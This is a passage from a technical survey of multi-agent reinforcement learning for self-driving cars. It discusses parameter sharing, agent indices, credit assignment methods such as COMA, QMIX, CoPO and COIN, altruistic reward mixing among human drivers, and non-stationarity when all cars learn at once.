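Training a shared policy cannot move it away from this point either. Car 1's own slope is $1-12p_2$ and car 2's is $1-12p_1$. If two separate networks start with $p_1=0.08$ and $p_2=0.09$, the slopes are −0.08 and +0.04, so car 1 learns to go less often and car 2 more often. This widens the difference and steepens both slopes, until car 2 always goes and car 1 always yields. These roles develop from a small initial difference, which cannot arise under sharing because both probabilities come from the same parameters and the same input.

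Letting the cars try again each second until at least one goes helps a little. If each second in which both wait carries a penalty of 0.01, the best fixed p gives an average of about 0.67, because the cars can be very cautious. If the penalty is 0.1, the best p is 1/11 and the average is exactly 0.

### More agents, and a worse case

Kuba and colleagues extend the problem to any even number n of agents. Each chooses 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round, and otherwise it earns nothing. Separate policies can always earn 1. If a shared policy chooses 0 with probability q, it earns

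$$2\,q^{n/2}(1-q)^{n/2},$$

which is largest at q = 1/2. The best shared policy therefore obtains only

$$\frac{J_{\text{share}}^*}{J^*}=\frac{2}{2^n}$$

of the optimum. With two agents this is a half, with four an eighth, and with ten about 0.2 per cent.

The result is correct, but it overstates the likely loss in traffic. The game's reward depends on which agents make up each half, but in traffic it rarely matters which cars go, and a rule like "half of these cars should go, whichever they are" is closer to what a junction requires. If any even split earned the reward, the best shared policy for ten agents would get 252/1,024 of the maximum, or about 25 per cent, and the loss would grow slowly with n instead of exponentially. The agents also observe nothing that distinguishes them, which is the least favourable case for a shared policy.

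Kuba and colleagues tested agents that had more to observe. They trained one of their own methods, with and without parameter sharing, on simulated robots whose body parts are separate agents. The shared version settled on worse policies, and the shortfall was larger with six agents than with two, although the shared version still beat the standard multi-agent version of PPO. On three StarCraft battles, every method they tried won all its games, including one with shared parameters. They conclude that separate networks are not necessarily needed there.

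### What can break the tie

Two real cars almost never observe the same thing. One may be nearer or faster, or have a clearer view. Any of these differences can break the tie, but only if it leads the two cars to take opposite actions and both can measure it well enough.

Arrival time is the most familiar one. A shared network can learn to go if its own car reached the gap first, and in a clear case exactly one car does. If each car independently misjudges the order with probability e, then both go with probability e(1 − e), and both wait equally often. The average reward is

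$$1-12\,e(1-e),$$

which is 0.88 for an error rate of 1 per cent and 0.43 for 5 per cent. Above one error in twelve, obeying the tie-breaker is worse than the blind policy that goes with probability 1/12. And the errors concentrate where the cars arrive almost together. A network's output usually changes gradually with its input, so nearly equal arrival times tend to produce nearly equal probabilities, unless training has made the network very sensitive to the difference.

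Cars that share a policy network can behave differently according to their positions if the network receives position as an input. In Gujgiczer and Szabó's work, four cars meet at a junction where traffic on one road has priority over traffic on the other. The network receives each car's coordinates and heading, so it can identify which road its own car is on and apply a different rule on each. Their list of basic inputs does not include the direction a car will turn. A left turn has lower priority than driving straight on, so when destinations vary, the network also needs that input to determine its car's priority.

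Many driving networks do not receive absolute position as an input. Konstantinidis and colleagues describe everything by distances and angles relative to each road user, so that a network trained on one street also works on a street that points in a different direction. However, if two cars approach a gap from opposite ends of a street, and rotating the scene by 180 degrees would swap them exactly, their relative observations are identical. They then cannot follow a rule such as "the northbound car goes", because neither car's input shows which one is northbound. Real streets are seldom this regular, but simulated ones can be, and a designer who wants such a rule has to add absolute direction to the input.

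Cars with memory can create a difference between themselves even if they start out identical. Suppose each car edges forward with probability one half while this is still harmless. If only one has moved, that car proceeds; otherwise both try again. This takes two rounds on average, so with a penalty of 0.1 per round the team earns an average of 0.8, compared with 0 for the best policy that ignores the past. One network can drive both cars if each car observes the other's movement and knows which movement was its own.

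A common signal must also show each car something different. If both cars see only the same coin fall heads, they still act alike. The traffic light mentioned earlier works only because it shows green to one road and red to the other.

### Numbering the cars

The most direct tie-breaker is an agent index, an extra input that identifies the car each copy of the network is driving. It is usually a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the car's position and zeros elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues already included the index in the observation, and Terry and colleagues proved what it makes possible in principle.

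Their proof is short. Replace every observation o of agent i by the pair (o, i). No two agents can now have the same observation. For any collection of separate policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$, one can therefore define a single policy

$$\pi\big(a\mid(o,i)\big)=\pi_i(a\mid o),$$

which makes each agent act exactly as its own policy would. If the collection was optimal, so is the single policy. Terry and colleagues describe this as allowing convergence to optimal policies. What the proof establishes is weaker, namely that a suitable function exists. It does not show that a network of a given size can represent the function, or that gradient steps will find it.

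Their experiments suggest that the form of the index matters a great deal. They trained shared networks on five video games and marked the agent's identity in the image in different ways, such as adding a layer that is all black or all white, or inverting the colours. In a game about gold prospectors and bankers, who have different actions and observations, the three best set-ups all used the black or white layer and scored between 29 and 40. The best set-up with any other marking scored 12. In a game with two identical players, six of the ten best set-ups had no index.

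An index is enough at a gap where the same two cars always meet, because car 1 can always go and car 2 can always yield. In a large fleet, however, any two cars may meet, and a policy that receives only its own car's number cannot determine whether the other car's number is higher. The network can at best make some fraction f of the fleet always go and the rest always yield. For two cars drawn at random, the average reward is then 2f − 12f², the same formula as before, with the same maximum of 1/12. If the policy also receives the other car's number, as if from a licence plate, the rule "the lower number goes" determines which car goes in every encounter. A one-hot vector also has a fixed length, so a network trained with 40 numbers has no input for a forty-first car, which removes one of the main advantages of sharing a policy.

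Conditioning avoids that problem because it uses a vehicle's characteristics rather than its identity, so a newcomer can be described in the same terms. But it cannot distinguish between two hatchbacks of the same size and style that meet at the gap, so they still need a tie-breaker.

### Several roles in one network

Even if the input includes a car's role, one network still has to learn all the roles. Christianos and colleagues tested this with coloured agents that must each move to the landmark of their own colour but cannot see what colour they are, like cars that are not given their destinations. When the input includes each agent's index, the network can learn from the rewards which colour each agent has, so it has all the information it needs. Its results still fell sharply with as few as three colours.

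The shared network still failed when Christianos and colleagues enlarged it in proportion to the number of colours, which suggests that its size was not the problem. They conclude that the agents interfere with each other's learning. For example, a simple network might add a score for the observation to a score for the car's index, and the car goes if the total is high. If two cars have the same observation but one should go and the other should yield, the first car's updates raise the observation's score and the second car's lower it. Only the index scores separate the cars. A deeper network mixes both inputs in the same weights, so the conflicting updates also disrupt what other cars have learned in those weights.

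Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, measured the conflict in two games. One rewards agents for choosing different actions, the other for choosing the same action. All agents observe the same thing, the previous choices of the whole group. The table gives the average reward:

| Agents | Must differ: separate networks | Must differ: shared | Must differ: shared with index | Must match: separate networks | Must match: shared | Must match: shared with index |
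|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The index recovers only a small part of what sharing loses when the agents have to behave differently. If they all have to behave the same way, sharing loses nothing, and the index does harm because it lets them behave differently. Driving requires both, often within seconds, because all cars should keep to the same side of the road but only one should enter the gap.

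Tessera and colleagues then removed the observation and gave the network only the agent's index. In the game that rewards different actions, this network did better than the one with both inputs for every number of agents they tried. The updates from different agents had partly conflicted when the network had both inputs, but were almost independent when it had only the index. A driving policy needs observations, so the problem is to keep the two inputs from interfering with each other.

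Selective parameter sharing, the solution of Christianos and colleagues, gives each group of similar agents its own network. Before the main training, the agents act at random, and a small auxiliary model learns to predict each agent's next observation and reward from its present observation, its action and a short code for its identity. The code can help only by expressing how this agent differs from the others, so similar agents end up with similar codes. A standard clustering method then sorts the codes into groups. The groups matched the true types of agent in all of their tests. Higher scores are better:

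| Task | Separate networks | One shared network | Shared with index | One network per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 agents, five colours | −401 | −1,438 | −547 | −372 |
| The same, with different sensors for each colour | −398 | −1,423 | −948 | −374 |
| 16 warehouse robots, two types | 0.33 | 1.03 | 21.3 | 32.3 |
| Ten StarCraft units, three types | 72 | 129 | 168 | 179 |

Grouping had the highest average in every row, though in StarCraft its lead over the index is within the variation between runs. For mixed traffic, this suggests using one network for lorries, one for cars and one for cyclists, each of which learns from plenty of examples. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge a harder case, in which agents with the same abilities and rewards must take different roles. The two hatchbacks at the gap are in this situation. They would fall into the same group and share a network, so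 grouping would not help them.

Later methods try to separate the roles inside a single system. Li, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Parameter Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, assign each type of agent to its own region of one network, which adds no trainable parameters. Tessera and colleagues use a hypernetwork, a second network that takes a code for the agent and outputs the weights of that agent's policy. The policy takes only the observation as input. Each update averages over each agent's experience before combining the agents, so noise in one agent's behaviour mixes less with the identity of another. Across 22 scenarios with up to 30 agents, the method performed about as well as six others, and the agents' behaviour was about as varied as with separate networks. None of the scenarios involved traffic, and on an open road a code for each individual agent would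 have the same difficulty as an index.

Agents can also be trained without sharing a network. The main method of Kuba and colleagues trains separate networks one after another, so that each update takes the previous ones into account, and *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) continues in that direction. This is practical for a robot with six parts, but in a city full of cars that come and go, every car would need its own network, which would learn only from that car's experience.

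### An index at the motorway merge

The follow-up to the forced-merge experiment, from October 2026, uses an index in driving. Yan and colleagues again train nine cars. They justify a shared network by the cars' identical dynamics, and they add a one-hot index so that the cars can act differently. The cars in the motorway lane vary in how much weight they give to keeping their speed, and the network has to adapt to each new mixture within a few gradient steps. After this adaptation, the merging car had no collisions in 5,000 test scenarios. It had six with a policy that had first learned a different mixture and then adapted in the same way.

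Yan and colleagues concede that sharing may restrict the available policies and make the result suboptimal, but they observe no such loss in their simulations. This is weak evidence that there was none, because they report no comparison with nine separate networks. The task also suits a shared network. Every car receives the positions, speeds and lanes of all nine, so the car on the ramp can recognise its role without an index, and the cars in the lane can tell their order from their positions. Every episode also fills the same nine places, so there is always an index for each car. The task would test a shared network much harder if each car had only a local view and could not number the cars around it.

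## Credit assignment: which vehicle earned the reward

A shared network learns from the pooled experience of all its cars. If those cars also share one reward, every decision in the pool gets the same reward, whatever the car did. Suppose 30 cars cross a junction in 20 seconds, each making one decision per second, and the team earns 24 points. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of those 600 decisions raised the reward and which lowered it.

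Part of this problem arises even with a single car. If the car brakes in the third second and so avoids a crash in the ninth, the training program has to credit the braking. The critic handles this credit over time, because its prediction of future reward rises as soon as the car is safer. Dividing credit between cars is a separate problem, which remains even when each car makes only one decision and the reward follows immediately. If thirty cars act and share one reward, the training program can't identify whose action changed it from that reward alone, even with a perfect prediction of the future.

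### How much noise the other cars add

Suppose the team reward is the sum $R=r_1+\dots+r_n$ of the cars' own rewards, which are independent and each have variance σ². If car 1's action affects only $r_1$, the other rewards are noise for car 1. The variance of R is nσ², so an average over m trials has variance nσ²/m. Car 1 therefore needs n times as many trials to estimate its action's effect as precisely as it could from $r_1$ alone.

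For example, suppose one action earns a car 1 point more than another, and the car's own reward has a standard deviation of 5. To estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.5, the car must try each action 200 times if it learns from its own reward, and 6,000 times if it learns from the sum of all 30 cars' rewards. Dividing the sum by 30 does not help, because it shrinks the one-point difference and the noise by the same factor.

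A shared network collects 30 times as much experience from 30 cars, which is just enough to offset the added variance from summing their rewards. Under the same assumptions, 30 cars with one network and one team reward learn about as fast as a single car with its own reward. The factor n is only a rough guide. In a jam all the cars' rewards fall together, so the variance of the sum grows faster than n, but a critic whose input includes the jam subtracts much of that variation.

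### The lazy agent

Besides slowing learning with noise, a team reward can lead a car to stop trying. Suppose three trained cars each earn the team a point by crossing a junction, and a fourth, untrained car can either join them or wait. If it crashes into one of them, neither gets across and the team loses 10 points. The team therefore scores 3 if the fourth car waits, 4 if it crosses safely and −8 if it crashes, so joining is worthwhile only if the car succeeds in more than about 92 per cent of its attempts. Below that rate, it earns more on average by waiting and receiving the 3 points from the other cars' crossings, but it gets no practice while it waits. If its reward counted only its own point and half of the crash penalty, the threshold would be about 83 per cent.

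*COIN*, the 2026 method for training several self-driving cars, calls cars that depend on the better actions of others "lazy agents". Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) report a severe failure of a team reward in driving in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*. They trained a shared policy in five simulated scenes with 10 to 40 cars. When the reward was the average over all cars on the road, the success rate was 0 per cent in every scene. When each car received its own reward, the same algorithm brought between 60 and 83 per cent of the cars to their destinations.

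Peng and colleagues attribute the failure to the weak link between one car's behaviour and the average reward. Their formula may also have contributed, because a car receives the average only while it is on the road. If the average is positive, a car may therefore earn more by delaying its arrival.

### Comparing with what the car did not do

Difference rewards, an early remedy, compare the team reward with what it would have been if one car had acted differently:

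$$D_i=R(s,a)-R\big(s,(c_i,a_{-i})\big).$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the other cars' actions and $c_i$ is a default action such as waiting. If the cars' rewards are independent, the other cars' terms cancel, which removes their noise. The second term does not depend on car $i$'s action, so an action that raises the team reward by 2 also raises $D_i$ by 2.

At the narrow gap, let the default be Yield. If both cars go, each receives −10 − 1 = −11. If only car 1 goes, it receives 1 and car 2 receives 0. Car 2 earns nothing by giving way, but it avoids the −11. (These credits do not add up to the team reward, which does no harm to learning.)

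The method needs the reward for an action that the car did not take. A simulator can compute it by repeating the step once for every car, so 30 cars need 30 extra steps for each real one. Each comparison covers only the action's immediate effect, so a car that harms the team can still receive a positive total over several steps. Suppose three cars would cross a junction each second if nothing blocked them. A fourth car stops in the middle and holds up one of them, so its difference reward is −1. In the next second, staying there would block all three, so it receives +3 for driving off. Its total is +2, although one fewer car has crossed. To prevent this, the simulator would have to run both alternatives to the end, with every other car reacting.

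Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces these repetitions with a critic. The critic estimates Q(s,a), the team's expected return after a joint action, and the advantage of car i is

$$A_i(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid\bar o_i)\,Q\big(s,(a_i',a_{-i})\big).$$

The sum averages over every action car i might have taken while the others' actions stay the same, so the designer does not have to choose a default action. If each car at the gap goes half of the time, car 1's baseline is −4.5 when car 2 goes. Going then has an advantage of −5.5 and yielding has one of +5.5, so car 1 receives credit for letting car 2 through.

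The baseline leaves the average update unchanged and reduces its noise, but only if the critic is accurate. The critic also has to evaluate joint actions that the cars rarely take, and with many cars the effect it must detect is small. If the team's return is about 500 and one car's choice changes it by 1, an error of half a per cent in the critic is larger than the effect. The formula also sums over a short list of actions, and with continuous steering that sum becomes an integral that the program has to approximate.

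### Splitting the team's value

Value decomposition finds the credits indirectly. It belongs to Q-learning, in which a network estimates the value of each action and the car takes the action with the highest estimate. Value decomposition networks (VDN), which Sunehag and colleagues proposed in 2017, write the team's value as a sum,

$$Q_{\text{tot}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_i(\tau_i,a_i),$$

where $\tau_i$ is car i's history of observations and actions. Training fits only the total to the team reward, and the individual terms adjust until their sum is right. When driving, each car picks the action with the highest $Q_i$, which also maximises the sum, so no central controller is necessary.

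QMIX (Rashid and colleagues, 2018) allows more than a sum. A mixing network combines the individual values, with weights that depend on the full state, under the condition

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0\quad\text{for every car } i.$$

The program takes the absolute value of the mixing weights, so raising one car's value can never lower the total. The cars can therefore still choose their actions separately.

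Neither form can represent the payoffs of the narrow gap. In a sum, the gain from going instead of yielding must be the same whatever the other car does, but at the gap it is 1 if the other yields and −11 if the other goes. QMIX lets the size of the gain vary but not its sign, and here the sign changes too. If all four combinations are equally common in the data, the best possible fits are:

| | True reward | Best sum (VDN) | Best monotonic fit (QMIX) |
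|---|---|---|---|
| Both go | −10 | −7 | −10 |
| Only car 1 goes | 1 | −2 | 0.67 |
| Only car 2 goes | 1 | −2 | 0.67 |
| Both yield | 0 | 3 | 0.67 |

If the rewards are fitted as a sum of the two cars' individual values, yielding has the higher value for each car, so neither moves. A monotonic fit is much closer to the true rewards, but it still gives yielding the higher value for each car, so again neither moves.

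The methods can still succeed at the gap, because the cars need only the best pair of actions, not the whole table. Suppose the network has an index for each car, and at some stage of training car 1 goes 97.5 per cent of the time and car 2 only 2.5 per cent. The best-fitting sum then values going 0.7 above yielding for car 1 and 10.7 below it for car 2, so car 1 correctly goes and car 2 correctly yields. Without an index, both cars go with the same probability p, and the sum values going 1 − 12p above yielding. Going therefore looks better only while p is below 1/12, and the two actions balance at p = 1/12, where the shared policy in the previous section also got stuck.

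### Value decomposition at junctions and merges

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Non-signalized Intersections*, applied QMIX to eight learning cars, one in each lane of a four-way junction. The other vehicles followed the IDM. The team reward favoured speed and penalised slow cars and collisions, and each car chose among seven accelerations ten times a second. A single network, with an index for each car, controlled all eight. The experiment included PPO, standard QMIX and a modified QMIX with returns that combine several time steps, limits on the reward and better initial settings.

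| | Modified QMIX | Original QMIX | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (m/s) | 13.52 | 11.32 | 10.48 |
| Fuel use (ml/s) | 2.06 | 2.20 | 2.27 |
| Collisions per episode | 0 | 0 | 4 |

These figures are for the best policy each method produced during training. When Guo and colleagues doubled the traffic and retrained the modified version, its speed fell to 12.61 metres per second and it had four collisions.

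The modifications account for more of the speed gain than the switch from PPO to QMIX, and they do not change how QMIX divides credit between cars. The cars observe only their own position and speed, so they cannot respond to each other in the usual sense. They must have learned something closer to a timetable, with a rule that forces a car to brake when it gets too close to another.

In a Delft master's thesis, *Cooperative Planning and Control for Connected and Automated Vehicles’ On-ramp Merging*, Zhang (2024) tested a similar idea on a motorway merge. The simulation had three learning cars, one on the ramp and one in each of two main lanes, and five simulated human drivers who followed fixed rules. Once per second, each learning car chose to change lanes, accelerate, brake or carry on. After 15,000 training episodes, the modified QMIX had no collisions at any of three traffic densities.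 The next table shows how much faster its cars drove than those of three other methods. Multi-agent advantage actor-critic (MAA2C) is a policy gradient method without COMA's counterfactual baseline.

| Vehicles per kilometre | Faster than QMIX | Faster than MAA2C | Faster than COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.09 | 10.8% | 16.0% | 80.3% |
| 13.64 | 7.6% | 7.1% | 58.2% |
| 18.18 | 11.3% | 11.9% | 54.5% |

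The comparison casts doubt on Zhang's claim that this solves the credit assignment problem. The percentages imply that ordinary QMIX and MAA2C differed by less than 5 per cent in speed at every density, so splitting the team's value made little difference by itself. COMA, which treats credit between cars most explicitly, was by far the slowest.

The thesis made two changes to QMIX. One is again a return that combines several time steps, which helps assign credit over time. The other is a filter that simulates each action for one second and removes those that would bring the car too close to a collision. The filter cut collisions at the start of training by 70.9 per cent and probably explains much of the perfect safety record. Separating the cars' contributions is also not very hard with only three learning cars, since by the earlier arithmetic the team reward makes the noise only three times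 as large.

### Paying each car for its own driving

Giving each car its own reward removes the credit assignment problem and makes the training signal clear. Peng and colleagues argue that in simulated traffic, where every driver has a separate destination, there is no team result to divide. But individual rewards also turn the team problem into a partially observable stochastic game (POSG), in which no car is rewarded for letting another in. If a car on the motorway loses 1 point by slowing down and a car on the ramp gains 5, the pair gains 4, but the motorway car keeps its speed because only its own reward counts in its training.

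Cars rewarded only for their own arrival can still learn to give way. Orłowski's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Applications of reinforcement learning methodologies to autonomous driving*, trained one shared policy with PPO on three tasks: two cars meeting at a narrowing, six merging from two lanes into one, and up to ten crossing a junction. Each car received 1 point for reaching its destination and nothing otherwise. The cars learned to give way in all three tasks, and at the junction 99.5 per cent of them reached their destinations. The narrowing took longest to learn, probably because two cars can easily block each other there.

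Orłowski explains that the cars had almost no reason to compete, because a crash ended the drive for everyone involved and arriving late carried only a small penalty. When the reward instead depended on average speed, the cars drove 35 per cent faster, but only 96.9 per cent arrived, and the share involved in collisions with other cars rose from 0.32 to 2.73 per cent.

A compromise between own and team rewards is to mix them, as Killing and colleagues did with the speeds of two cars. For any number of neighbours, the formula is

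$$r_i'=(1-\lambda)\,r_i+\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_i}r_j,$$

where $N_i$ is the set of car i's k neighbours and λ is between 0 and 1.

With one neighbour, the driver on the motorway slows down if λ is above 1/6. With ten neighbours, the average includes only a tenth of the merging car's gain, so λ must exceed 2/3. If λ is fixed at one half, the driver lets the merging car in when there are fewer than five neighbours and refuses when there are more, although the driver's loss and the merging car's gain are the same in both cases.

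To maximise the total for the car and its neighbours, every reward must have the same weight, which requires λ = k/(k + 1). This is 1/2 for one neighbour and 5/6 for five. But a higher λ also brings the noise back. Under the earlier assumptions, the number of trials a car needs to learn how its action affects its own reward grows by the factor

$$1+\frac{\lambda^2}{k(1-\lambda)^2}.$$

For five neighbours, it is 1.2 at λ = 1/2 and 6 at λ = 5/6, the same as for a team reward shared by six cars. Lowering λ gives a clearer signal but a slightly wrong objective.

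### Learning the weight

The method that Peng and colleagues propose, coordinated policy optimisation (CoPO), learns the weight during training. It writes the mixture with an angle φ, as $\cos\varphi\; r_i+\sin\varphi\;\bar r_{N_i}$, where $\bar r_{N_i}$ is the average reward within a fixed distance of the car. Between 0° and 90° this is the formula above in another scale, with λ = 1/2 at 45°. (Negative angles would reward a car for harming its neighbours.) Training repeats four steps:

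1. The program draws the cars' angles from a normal distribution.
2. It updates the shared policy with PPO, using separate critics for own and neighbours' rewards and mixing the two advantages by the same formula.
3. It estimates how slightly different angles would have changed this update, and whether the change would have raised the average reward of all cars.
4. It shifts the mean and spread of the distribution in the direction that helps.

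The average reward of all cars is too noisy to train the whole policy, as the 0 per cent result showed. CoPO uses it to set only two numbers, for which a noisy signal may be good enough. The success rates, averaged over eight training runs, were:

| Scene | Initial cars | Own reward only | Neighbours' average only | CoPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 40 | 70.8% | 65.7% | 73.7% |
| Junction | 30 | 60.5% | 66.8% | 79.0% |
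| Toll station | 40 | 82.9% | 57.3% | 86.1% |
| Bottleneck | 20 | 72.4% | 71.6% | 79.7% |
| Car park | 10 | 61.1% | 6.3% | 65.0% |

CoPO was ahead in every scene, with a clear lead at the junction and a small one at the roundabout. The exact size of these gains is doubtful because of another test in the paper, which fixed the distribution close to 0° so that the mixture was almost the same as a car's own reward. At the toll station, the success rate was 60.5 per cent with this mixture and 82.9 per cent with the car's own reward, while at the junction it was 70.2 per cent with the mixture and 60.5 per cent with the car's own reward. Since nearly identical rewards gave such different results, details of the training may also explain part of CoPO's lead.

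*COIN* later reran CoPO's published code in the same simulator and found less benefit. CoPO beat training on each vehicle's own reward by about 5 percentage points at the junction and 2 at the roundabout, but did slightly worse at the bottleneck.

### The counterfactual idea in 2026

*COIN* combines reward mixing with COMA's idea of a counterfactual. It describes two of the methods in between, TraCo (2023), which estimates a car's contribution to the cars within 40 metres, and SoLPO (2025), which merges each car's reward with its neighbours'. In COIN itself, each car maximises its own return plus the return from the average reward of all cars, which amounts to a fixed λ of one half with every car as a neighbour.

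The training algorithm, TD3, suits continuous steering and acceleration. Its policy outputs one definite action instead of probabilities, and the program adjusts the policy in the direction in which the critic's value rises. For each car, COIN maximises

$$Q^{I}(o_i,a_i)+Q^{G}(s,a_i,a_{-i})-V^{b}(s,a_{-i}),\qquad a_i=\mu_\theta(o_i),$$

where $Q^I$ is the value of the car's own future rewards, $Q^G$ that of the team average, and $V^b$ a counterfactual baseline that leaves out the car's own action. (The original critics also receive the car's observation.) The success rates below are averages over 160 test episodes:

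| Scene | Own reward, PPO | CoPO | Own reward, TD3 | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, 30 cars | 70.0% | 75.2% | 72.7% | 88.8% |
| Roundabout, 40 cars | 67.0% | 69.0% | 81.1% | 90.7% |
| Bottleneck, 20 cars | 71.5% | 70.6% | 87.9% | 96.3% |

Collision rates also fell, at the junction from 21.8 per cent with TD3 and own rewards to 3.9 per cent. These are large gains, but the counterfactual baseline is unlikely to be the cause. The baseline, $V^b$, does not depend on the car's own action, so its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is zero and it drops out of the policy update. In COMA, a baseline reduces the noise from randomly chosen actions, but TD3's update does not multiply a return by the gradient of a random action's log-probability. The credit comes from the gradient of $Q^G$ with respect to the car's action, which measures how the team's value would change if this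 car steered slightly differently while the others kept their actions.

That slope is useful only if the critic represents the interactions well. COIN's critic has one module that learns how each pair of cars affects each other, and another that weighs the influence of all cars on the team. Without these modules, the success rate was 67.6 per cent at the junction and 80.1 per cent at the roundabout, slightly below TD3 trained only on each car's own reward. The team objective therefore improved results only when the critic modelled how the cars affected each other. Switching from PPO to TD3 also helped more at the roundabout and bottleneck than CoPO's reward mixing did, so part of what looks like a credit assignment problem may be a weakness of the learning algorithm.

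### Altruistic cars among human drivers

Mixing rewards is harder when some neighbours are human drivers who are not learning. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) simulated four automated cars among about 20 human drivers on a motorway, where another vehicle had to merge from a ramp on which it could not stop. An angle again sets the balance between a car's own reward and a social reward. The reward also separates altruism towards other automated cars from altruism towards humans, and gives more weight to nearby vehicles.

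When a human drove the merging vehicle, most merges failed if the automated cars were selfish or altruistic only towards each other. When they were also altruistic towards human drivers, 12.2 per cent failed. One car typically slowed down to open a gap while the others sped up to make room, and on average both automated and human-driven vehicles travelled further than with selfish cars. The best altruism angle was between fully selfish and fully altruistic.

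The social part of the reward includes a bonus for a successful merge, which Toghi and colleagues describe as about ten times as influential as the other terms. This result therefore doesn't show that general consideration for others is enough on its own. The designers identified the helpful outcome in advance and rewarded it directly, which is easy at one ramp but harder in a city.

The follow-up, *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022), added motorway exits and varied the simulated human drivers from cautious to aggressive. They differed in the gaps they kept, how hard they braked and how much they considered others when changing lanes. Altruism improved safety and distance travelled most among aggressive drivers, because cautious ones let the merging vehicle in anyway. One of the team's earlier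 altruistic systems crashed in 1.1 per cent of episodes among cautious drivers, 9.4 per cent among moderate ones and 14.8 per cent among aggressive ones. The new system, which also replaces actions that would soon cause a collision, crashed less often with all three types of driver.

Altruistic cars trained among cautious drivers did badly among aggressive ones. Valiente and colleagues suspect that the cars had learned to rely on the human drivers to make room, which would be another case of the lazy agent. The cars had received the merge bonus for other drivers' work, so they had no reason to learn to open a gap. Training among moderate drivers or a mixture of all three types transferred much better.

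### Whether any fixed weight is right

The dependence of the best λ on the number of neighbours also appears in Orłowski's junction experiments. He mixed each car's speed-based reward with the average reward of all cars in the episode, giving the average a weight of one half. This raised the arrival rate from 96.9 to 97.65 per cent and lowered the share of collisions between cars from 2.73 to 2.16 per cent. Average speed hardly changed overall, but it rose when there were more than five cars and fell when there were fewer. With the full weight on the average, training did not converge. He tried no other values, so a different weight may well work better than one half in light traffic.

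CoPO can learn different distributions of angles for a toll station and a roundabout, but within one scene it uses the same distribution whether a car has two neighbours or twelve. Making λ depend on the current number of neighbours would correct the dilution but add noise in dense traffic, where credit assignment is already hardest.

Another option is to make the weight an input to the shared policy, as Killing and colleagues did with cooperativeness in the narrow lane. Peng and colleagues tried this at a simplified roundabout, expressing the weight as an angle. Each car received a random angle between 0° and 90° during training, and all cars used the same angle in each test. The success rate peaked at an intermediate angle. With one trained network, a fleet operator can choose the angle that gives the best traffic flow, and someone who needs realistic simulated drivers can use a range of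 angles.

However, an angle that works well when every car uses it may be a poor choice for one car alone. At the motorway merge, Toghi and colleagues made only one of the four automated cars altruistic, the one in the best position to open a gap. It could not open one without the others' help, and 74.4 per cent of the merges failed.

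## Non-stationarity: when every vehicle learns at once

A car that slows down to open a gap achieves little unless its neighbours make room as well, and during training those neighbours keep changing how they drive. In training round k, car i experiences the transition function

$$T_i^{k}(s,a_i,s')=\sum_{a_{-i}}\Big[\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j^{k}(a_j\mid o_j)\Big]\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

This extends the earlier two-car formula to any number of cars. The product contains the other cars' current policies, so $T_i^k$ changes between rounds whenever those cars learn something that affects car i. Researchers call this drift non-stationarity.

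A car's expected return can therefore change while its own policy stays the same, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out. At the narrow gap, a car that always goes earns the team −4.5 on average if the other car yields half of the time, and 0.45 if the other car yields 95 per cent of the time. A car's learning curve can thus rise because the other car yields more often, even if its own policy has not improved.

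### The switch at the narrow gap

Suppose the other car yields with probability q. With the usual team reward (1 if one car goes, 0 if neither does, −10 if both do), the two actions are worth

$$\text{Go: } q-10(1-q)=11q-10,\qquad \text{Yield: } 1-q.$$

Going is better when 12q exceeds 11, so when q is above 11/12, or about 91.7 per cent.

Suppose now that both cars yield 95 per cent of the time. With q = 0.95, going is worth 0.45 to each car and yielding 0.05. If both switch to the better action, both always go and the team gets −10. Each car now faces a partner that never yields, so both switch to yielding and neither moves. Then q is 1, both switch back to going, and the cycle repeats. The average reward falls from 0.07 before the first switch to −5 over the cycle, even though every switch was the right response to the data the car had.

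If only car 1 had switched, the average would have risen to 0.45. Car 2 would then have learned to yield every time, raising the average to 1.

Even a settled arrangement has a threshold of this kind. Suppose car 1 always goes and car 2 always yields. If car 2 starts to experiment and goes in more than one encounter in twelve, car 1 does better to yield. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) analyse such thresholds in *The Price of Paranoia*, using coordination games where each agent's learning steps act as noise for its partner. They find that under standard learning, cooperation collapses irreversibly once the noise passes a critical level, even when cooperating is much better for everyone.

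### What the drift breaks

The single-agent convergence guarantees assume a fixed target. They typically require step sizes $\alpha_t$ whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum, a condition that *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* traces to work on stochastic approximation from 1951. Steps of size 1/t satisfy this condition and make the estimate the plain average of all experience so far. Suppose the other car goes in 10 per cent of the first 900 encounters and in 2 per cent of later ones. A learner that averages needs another 237 encounters before its estimate falls below 1/12 and it learns that going is now worthwhile. A constant step size reduces the weight of old encounters sooner, but the estimate then never stops fluctuating.

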